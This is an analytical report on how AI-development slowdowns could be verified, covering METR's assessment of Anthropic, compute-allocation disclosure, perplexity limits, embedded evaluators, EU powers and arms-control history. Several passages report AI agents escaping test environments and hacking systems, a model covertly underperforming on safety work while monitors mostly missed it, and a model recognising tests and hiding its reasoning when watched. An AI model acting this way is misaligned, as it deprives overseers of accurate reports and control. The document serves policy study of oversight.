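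The number of people affected depends on how the treaty defines the research it restricts. Scher's estimates run from thousands, if the definition covers only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, if it covers every software engineer and every chip company employee. The broader definition would make it easier for a state to disguise persecution as inspection. International judges, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches, and a researcher's own government could sit in on interviews to prevent abuse by foreign inspectors. But a researcher whose government runs the secret project would find it harder to speak freely with that government in the room.

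## What can AI companies keep from those who check them?

A company that has agreed to slow down its AI development can break that agreement without hiding any chips. Even if it complies, its data centres stay where they are, its staff keep coming to work, and its products may keep improving for months as it releases models it had already trained. Compliance depends on what the company is training now, how its researchers use models no outsider has seen, and what their experiments are for. Outsiders learn about these things mainly from the company itself.

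Product launches are a poor guide to how fast a company is developing AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, and its researchers' recent gains in speed came from these internal models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump and otherwise progressed at its usual rate. The internal models make that hard to believe. A company that stopped releasing models but kept training them would look, from outside, much like one that had slowed its development.

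Companies also choose how to label their work. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might count as safety research, product development or an advance in capability. An invited evaluator can ask about these labels, but the company usually decides which evidence to show and how much of it the evaluator may publish. The most thorough test so far of what an invited evaluator can learn took place at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

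### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of work for one person. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

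Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and data on how much it spent running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore judged Anthropic's measurements of the models without repeating them.

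Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about how hard the tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other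 companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A verifier who tracked only the growth of Anthropic's training compute would therefore have noticed nothing unusual in a year when progress roughly doubled, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on counting chips. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but called that figure substantially uncertain. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even a researcher who can set up ten experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for chips to run them.

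METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months. But it was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator with a shorter visit or less data might well have published one of the earlier answers.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. The full report ran to about 100 pages. A table in the public version lists the kinds of evidence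 missing from it, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was studying.

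This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a second evaluator or a government body that can keep secrets. thezvi suggests that the US Congress should ask for the full report and subpoena Anthropic to get it.

The redactions at least didn't limit what METR itself could see, but a different decision limited what it could find out. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. It did so midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion about the division, which several proposals for restraint would limit. A verifier could not work on such terms, because a company that can withdraw a question midway could withdraw the one that would expose a breach.

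METR also disclosed its own conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR added that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It criticised the redactions anyway, but even scrupulous evaluators would face this pressure, because the companies choose whom to invite back.

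### A true statement that misled

METR also reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version differed in giving a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

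The public sentence was accurate by that measure, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could not have told from it whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Agreements with numerical thresholds encourage companies to make this kind of declaration. A verifier will learn more by asking for the estimate and its range of error than by asking only whether a company is above or below the threshold.

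METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

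In May, an earlier review by METR (2026) had found more ordinary problems in the same part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of evidence that appeared later, but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Its summary had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". None of this suggests that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone, but people who read only the summary would have had little chance of noticing the miscount.

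Even a careful report goes out of date quickly. The August report described the situation on 15 July, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and METR finished its work on 29 October. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, it made roughly as much progress in the three and a half months between those dates as it would previously have made in seven.

### Publishing how a company uses its chips

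Companies could be required to publish how they divide their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could support a slowdown in which companies keep their chips but devote fewer of them to making models stronger.

Each company would first log every job that runs on its chips, recording how many chip-hours the job used, on which type of chip, who started it, and which model, code or data it involved. For work done by AI agents, it would also record which agent launched which job. The company would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit across chip types and sort the jobs into categories, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Capabilities work would include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that this category is hard to define precisely. They think the exact wording matters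 little as long as nobody can use work outside the category to advance capabilities substantially.

A company without any limit might publish figures like these, which Dean and Larsen invented as an example:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that advances capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that later feed into training | 2% |
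| Other research and development | 4% |
| AI classifiers that look for misuse | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

The 2% is listed separately because a company can train its next model on what the current one writes for customers. Adding it to the first row brings the share that advances capabilities to 66%. In the example of a slowdown, that share falls to 20% and customers get 51%.

The company might publish such figures every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. If 10% of the compute outside that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If 1% were mislabelled, the chance would be 26%. The sample helps only if someone outside the company draws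 it and the auditor can recognise a misleading description, and the second condition is harder to meet.

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could verify a slowdown. A company gains little by distorting its figures while they are only for information. Once the figures determine how fast it may develop new models, every job it moves to another category can earn it money and help it get ahead of rivals. Executives might lie, or employees might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. Some of the loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen don't require an outright lie. A company could use computing power that its log doesn't cover, or classify capabilities work as something else whenever its purpose was unclear. They therefore want companies to state explicitly that they do neither, in a document where false statements carry legal penalties. They suggest starting with the safety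 framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible.

They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies are under strong pressure to cheat. An audit with that margin of error suits a limit on overall pace much better than a ban on training any dangerous model. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a declared share of 20% could really be 26%, which is still far enough below 66% to confirm that the company had slowed down a great deal. But at a company with a million H100e, 6% is 60,000 H100e. Running at half of peak speed for a year, those would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 40 times the compute that went into GPT-4. The 6% estimate rests on argument rather than on a trial with companies that were trying to cheat.

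A blunter rule would leave auditors less to classify. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a first option, that the US government order a temporary pause in improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by, for example, requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Auditors would then not have to argue about the purpose of each experiment, because companies should not be running any. They would still have to know which inference served customers and which produced training data for a later model.

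Anthropic has begun to publish some figures voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first snapshot of how much AI research AI systems perform, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor such figures, which would reopen the question it had withdrawn from METR.

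### Could a single score define the limit?

Measuring the models directly would avoid disputes about how a company labels its research. This is part of the appeal of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI suggested using when it proposed a ceiling on capability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the proposal, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came up with the idea of using perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

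To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability the model assigned to each piece before seeing that piece. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If the probabilities for a three-piece text are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is the cube root of that, or 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

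The measure is useful to a verifier because a computer can calculate it without human graders or exam questions, and because no model is close to predicting every text perfectly, whereas many benchmarks have become too easy for the best models. The parties would have to agree on the test texts, and on a common unit because models divide text into pieces of different lengths.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Gaming is a bigger problem for a limit than for a competition, because a developer can stay within the limit just by making a model predict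 text worse, which is much easier than making it predict well enough to win.

The point about reinforcement learning is probably more serious, because it applies even to honest companies. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or running a long project without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If perplexity were the only measure, companies would have a strong incentive to invest in training that doesn't affect it, and capabilities could rise quickly while the score barely changed.

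These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but weaker against OpenAI's suggestion of using perplexity alongside other evaluations, because a company would then have to distort several measures at once. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues more broadly that nobody can measure the frontier. If Lambert is right, no combination of tests would be precise enough to serve as a ceiling, and verifiers would have to limit inputs such as compute instead.

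### Evaluators on the inside

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. He called this access the key step towards making it possible to verify any commitment to slow down, and committed Anthropic to providing it without waiting for others. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. McCandlish described METR's autumn assessment as separate from this programme.

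An evaluator who works inside the company all year could see a new model when staff begin to use it, instead of hearing about it months later, and could ask why a team's work doesn't match its stated purpose. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for the state and can compel a bank to answer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

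Seven weeks later, METR published reports with conclusions that were uncomfortable for Anthropic, just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so METR's social ties did not prevent it from being critical. But Gyges was right about authority. Anthropic decided what METR could examine and publish, and METR could only tell readers about those restrictions.

Legislation could require companies to give evaluators access that is now voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. Such a law would still have to settle who pays the evaluators, who chooses them, and whether they may tell the government what a company has redacted from the public version.

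### Auditors and regulators

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to check against.

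A company that hires its own auditor can also replace a difficult one. Financial auditing has the same weakness, which is why the law regulates financial auditors' independence and punishes false accounts. Until AI auditing has comparable rules, the reliability of a clean report will depend heavily on the terms of the auditor's contract with the company.

The European Union does not need a company's invitation to check its AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

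The Act may soon face a first test. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported, via Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, as The Next Web noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

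If the lawyers are right, the Commission could examine a model that a company sells in Europe but might have no power over a stronger one that the company is still testing or uses only for its own research. A company could then avoid inspection by delaying a release, and European inspectors could not reach the models that matter most to an agreement on restraint. If the Commission's powers do cover such testing, it could insist on an answer, which METR could not do. Neither reading would give the Commission a general power to enforce a limit on the pace of research, because the Act does not contain one.

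### What a company does not know about itself

All of these arrangements depend on someone at the company who knows the right answer and can be made to share it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, so the company could honestly have declared only a range.

Companies may also know less than they think about what their own models do. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly done worse work on some safety research, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had already spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal AI agents up to July. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR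 has not verified this.

Testing does not fully reveal what a model can do. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A model that recognises a test might also underperform, and the company could then sincerely declare that the model was below an agreed limit when it exceeded that limit.

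Dean and Larsen expect that if chief executives and boards were legally liable for the figures on compute, they would order much more thorough checks of their own staff and systems before signing. Those checks would help most with problems a company can find by looking, such as a team that has mislabelled its experiments, and less with a model whose abilities nobody yet knows how to measure.

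## How did earlier treaties miss hidden programmes, and how were these found?

Governments have checked one another's nuclear, chemical and biological activities for decades, yet some states have hidden large weapons programmes. Iraq, the Soviet Union and Iran each did so after joining a treaty that forbade such work. In all three cases, something other than a routine inspection revealed the programme.

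### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Member states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. Thorne (1992) recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that they inspected two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was doing secret work in other buildings, some next to the inspected ones.

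Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that Iraq's programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991. Its main method of enriching uranium was to send a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which separates the lighter kind needed for a bomb from the heavier kind. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it, and foreign experts did not expect anyone to revive it. Davis and Kay, who both served as inspectors in Iraq, call this a major intelligence error.

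Iraq designed its plant at Tarmiya to hold 70 of these machines and produce 15 to 30 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Eight machines were running when the Gulf War began in January 1991. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

Iraq also had a quicker route to a bomb, using highly enriched reactor fuel that IAEA inspectors regularly checked. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to seize this fuel after the routine inspection of November 1990 and turn it into metal for a weapon by April 1991. Visits were six months apart, so inspectors could have found nothing wrong in November and returned after the metal was ready.

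The safeguards agreement covered all of Iraq's nuclear material. In practice, it largely limited inspectors to certain points in declared facilities, and they learned little about the rest of the country, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010). The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so, and Davis and Kay found no record that any government had requested one in Iraq. Intelligence agencies did little better. The American-led coalition's target list contained two nuclear sites on 16 January 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but inspectors eventually found more than 20.

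### A defector, satellite photographs and a water tower

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered the country in April 1991 to declare and give up its weapons of mass destruction, and gave inspectors a new right to go anywhere.

The first team arrived in May and found bombed buildings that Iraqi crews had stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya the inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply, which did not fit Iraq's claim that the plant made transformers. During their visit an electrical engineer fled the country and described a vast enrichment project. Reconnaissance photographs then showed crews digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors left.

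The second team followed the discs, which turned out to be parts of the magnets, to a military site. Guards refused to let them in on 23 June, and when the inspectors got in three days later the site was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived at another base without warning. Guards stopped them again, but some of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Others drove about 30 kilometres around the base and photographed nearly 100 trucks while Iraqi security men shot at them. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment work, along with nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

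The engineer could say what the equipment was, the photographs showed where it had gone, and the inspectors obtained proof that Iraq could not explain away. Davis and Kay note that before the war the IAEA would probably have rejected such intelligence if offered it.

Even with these powers, the inspectors' work took years. The Security Council had planned on 45 days for dealing with the forbidden equipment, but inspectors largely finished in early 1994, according to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004). Iraq also kept giving false answers, including that it had developed centrifuges, another enrichment technology, at Tuwaitha. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq began to hand over documents before he could reveal what they contained. The IAEA then confirmed its long-held belief that the centrifuge work had taken place in Rashdiya, a suburb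 of Baghdad.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

After 1991 the IAEA's member states agreed that its existing agreements entitled it to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol of 1997 strengthened these checks by requiring states that accept it to report much more about their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places, including undeclared buildings at nuclear sites. Baute, who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, argues that under these rules Iraq could not have hidden most of its work at Tuwaitha.

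That seems right for Tuwaitha but is less certain for Tarmiya, which was not a declared nuclear site. Inspectors would still have needed a reason to go there. Baute thinks fuller declarations, published information and tips from other governments would have given them one. The protocol is also voluntary, and several states with nuclear facilities have not accepted it.

### A Soviet ban without inspections

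The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

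Most of the new work went to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology business. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, reports that it had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 employees at its height, plus another 15,000 at military facilities. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of any site's activity. Leitenberg adds that at least seven or eight reserve factories could together have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

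Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) describe the programme's layers of cover stories. Local people heard that an institute did civilian work, while people with more access heard that it worked on defence against biological weapons. Only a small group had clearance to know that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, this group was 30 people out of 4,200. Others surely guessed, and one leading scientist in the programme said that only a novice could have failed to understand what the work was for.

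In 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). American officials protested six or seven times over the following years, but Soviet officials denied everything and accused them of damaging the treaty. Without a right to inspect, other governments could not prove what they strongly suspected. Davis also blames Western governments, which had closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the United States gave up its own biological weapons.

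The programme stayed secret until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British and American leaders and officials raised the matter privately as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied the programme existed, although Politburo papers prove he knew about it. Zilinskas notes that the public learned Pasechnik's name only in 1994.

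Russia admitted the violation in 1992 and promised access to its military laboratories. Its negotiators then insisted on settling definitions and procedures before any visit, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories in return. The talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and nobody outside Russia knew whether the programme had completely ended.

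After 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews that this did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. He seems less sure in his book with Raymond Zilinskas, which, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, suggests that the story may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief in such a programme. A party to an AI agreement would take the same risk if it let its rival overestimate its secret work, perhaps to seem stronger.

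### Natanz

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Satellite photographs published that December showed two suspicious sites in Iran. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002) pointed out that only an on-site inspection could determine what the sites were for. IAEA inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003 and found a plant designed for more than 50,000 centrifuges. Iran later acknowledged that it had been working on centrifuges for 18 years.

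Under the IAEA's original inspection rules, a state did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. In 1992 the IAEA asked states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it, but Iran did not accept this until 2003. Building the Natanz enrichment plant in secret was therefore not clearly a violation, although Iran had broken its agreement by enriching uranium elsewhere without reporting it. An AI treaty that required states to declare data centres only once the chips arrived would also let them build in secret.

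### Why the known cases mislead

The known cases make secret programmes look shorter-lived than they are, because they leave out programmes that are still hidden. Suppose that many states start secret programmes in the same year and that each programme has a 5% chance of exposure every year. After 20 years, 36% are still secret. Those exposed by then stayed hidden for just under nine years on average, but the average for all the programmes, once the rest are exposed, will be 20 years.

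Successes are also missing from the record, because a government that drops a plan for fear of getting caught rarely announces it. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected one enrichment method partly because buying the equipment would have attracted attention. Trade monitoring therefore limited their choices, though it did not stop the programme.

Chance played a large part in exposing these programmes. Inspectors would have had no right to search all of Iraq in 1991 if it had not invaded Kuwait. If Pasechnik had not defected, the Soviet programme might have stayed secret until Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, defected in 1992.

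### An inspection that no state may refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses undeclared sites by letting any member demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any facility in another member state. The accused state has no right to refuse. According to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the treaty's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection and needs a three-quarters majority to do so. Inspectors then have up to 84 consecutive hours.

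The host can still protect its secrets. British officials who held practice inspections at government sites concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow inspectors some access, as long as the access was limited and staff prepared carefully.

In more than 29 years, no state has demanded a challenge inspection. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but had not requested an inspection. Tucker gives several reasons for this reluctance. A request may reveal how the accuser got its information, the accused state may demand an inspection in return, and politics affects whom a government is willing to accuse. Some members also regard the procedure as an abuse of power.

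The accuser also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. If a government is 80% sure that a site is breaking the treaty, and thinks inspectors would have a 40% chance of finding proof of a real violation, the chance of proof is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. The government should therefore expect inspectors to find no proof about two times in three, even though its accusation is probably right. Tucker thinks inspectors would be unlikely to find filled munitions, and expects suspicious discrepancies at best.

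States have sometimes preferred other procedures to challenge inspections. After a gas attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, governments relied on special investigations set up for the Syrian war. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examined how a member might use its right to request a challenge inspection, which no member had used.

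Nobody can tell how many violations the possibility of a challenge inspection has prevented. But some officials and analysts were already worried in 2002 that it would stop deterring violations if no state ever requested one. An AI treaty could make inspections less politically contentious by letting the inspection body start a search itself, or by requiring a few searches each year at randomly chosen sites, so that an inspection would not amount to an accusation.

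### Would a hidden AI project be easier to find?

Physical traces help inspectors less than the size of data centres suggests. Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation, enough for roughly 175,000 H100e. Analysts saw the plant during the Gulf War but thought it might make centrifuges or missiles. It had no air defences or rings of fences to mark it as important, because the whole area around it was closed to civilians. Satellites are much better now, and the cooling equipment of a large data centre is fairly distinctive. But nuclear inspectors can also swab surfaces and analyse the particles, which can reveal enrichment long after it has stopped. A chip keeps no comparable trace of a training run once its owner has erased its memory.

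The Soviet case also gives little reason to rely on informants. If the share of fully cleared staff at Vector (30 in 4,200) was typical, about 460 of the programme's 65,000 people officially knew its purpose. Between 1975 and Pasechnik's defection in 1989, they worked a total of about 6,800 person-years, so one decisive defection in that time is a rate of about 0.015% per person per year. At that rate, a covert AI project with 200 insiders would have only a 3% chance of exposure in a given year, compared with 87% if each insider had a 1% annual chance of reporting it.

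This estimate is crude because it rests on one defection, one institute and the programme's peak size, all from a police state with closed borders. Rewards, asylum and easier communication could raise the rate a great deal, especially in open countries. But the estimate shows that a programme with a large staff can stay hidden if few of them know the secret and those few are afraid.

Legitimate uses can hide forbidden ones in both biology and AI. An article in War on the Rocks draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. The article places AI computing between the two. A large cluster is a visible industrial installation, but it may serve customers, researchers and spies at the same time. An inspector checking for forbidden training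 could therefore also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, or how a company organises its most valuable work.

AI differs from nuclear weapons most in how fast it develops. Iraq began work on enriching uranium with magnets in 1982 and still lacked the material for a bomb nine years later, so even a check that was years late could have been useful. After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA took six years to adopt the Additional Protocol. Algorithms are improving threefold a year, so if closing a loophole in an AI treaty also took six years, a given capability would by then need about 700 times less compute than at the start.

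A small hidden amount matters more at some stages of the work than at others. Iraq secretly produced about six grams of plutonium, which was a violation but far too little for a bomb. Biological agents multiply, so a small stock of seed cultures can start large-scale production. Training a frontier model is more like the nuclear case, because a few undeclared chips can't do it quickly. Once the model is finished, it is more like a seed culture, since anyone who steals a copy can make as many more as they like.

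### Encouraging precedent or false comparison?

Baute concludes from Iraq that inspections work and that nothing can replace them. But he adds that inspectors need technical skill, political independence and support from other governments, and that the inspected state has to do what they ask. Iraq began to comply only after losing a war, and it did so grudgingly. Neither the United States nor China would accept an AI agreement on those terms.

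Baker and colleagues argue that extreme shared dangers have led rivals to cooperate before, and that this can happen quickly, citing the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. A frightening AI incident might also lead rivals to cooperate. But the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme while it negotiated the treaty banning such weapons, so a government's willingness to sign a treaty is weak evidence that it will comply.

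An article in War on the Rocks argues that past treaties are a useful guide to verification methods but a poor guide to whether states will want restraint. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons. If a large enough lead in AI brought lasting dominance, the leading state would have much less reason to accept limits. The article considers a more modest bargain: the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither would face a cap on what it could build. Each side would have warning of the other's large runs, which is most attractive when neither expects a small lead to last.

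Better technology may not make even that bargain easier. AI tools that help a monitor spot an undeclared training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance records, including records the inspected party handed over years earlier. War on the Rocks therefore proposes that the inspected party be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible for frontier AI against a determined state.

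## What does a refusal to be inspected show?

In June 1991 Iraqi guards twice kept inspectors out of bases that held parts of a secret enrichment programme. Cases like this can make any refusal look like an admission. The argument is that a party that keeps to a limit loses nothing by letting inspectors in and gains its rivals' confidence, while a cheat would be exposed, so anyone who refuses is probably cheating.

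Economists worked out a precise version of this argument for markets. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied sellers who know how good their products are and buyers who do not. If sellers can prove their quality, the best ones will, and buyers will then think less of those who stay silent. That gives the next best sellers a reason to prove theirs, and the same reasoning applies at each lower level of quality. Economists call this "unraveling". Paul Milgrom reached the same result independently in the same year.

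The same reasoning applies to a limit on AI. Suppose five companies have promised to do no research on stronger models but spend 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their compute on it. Rivals know these five figures but not which company each belongs to. Every company can prove its figure for free and wants rivals to believe the figure is low. If all five stay silent, rivals will assume the average, 20%, for each. The companies at 0% and 10% can improve on that by showing their records. The average of the other three is then 30%, so the company at 20% comes forward too. That raises the average of the last two to 35%, and the company at 30% follows. Only the company at 40% stays silent, and rivals can work out its figure from that.

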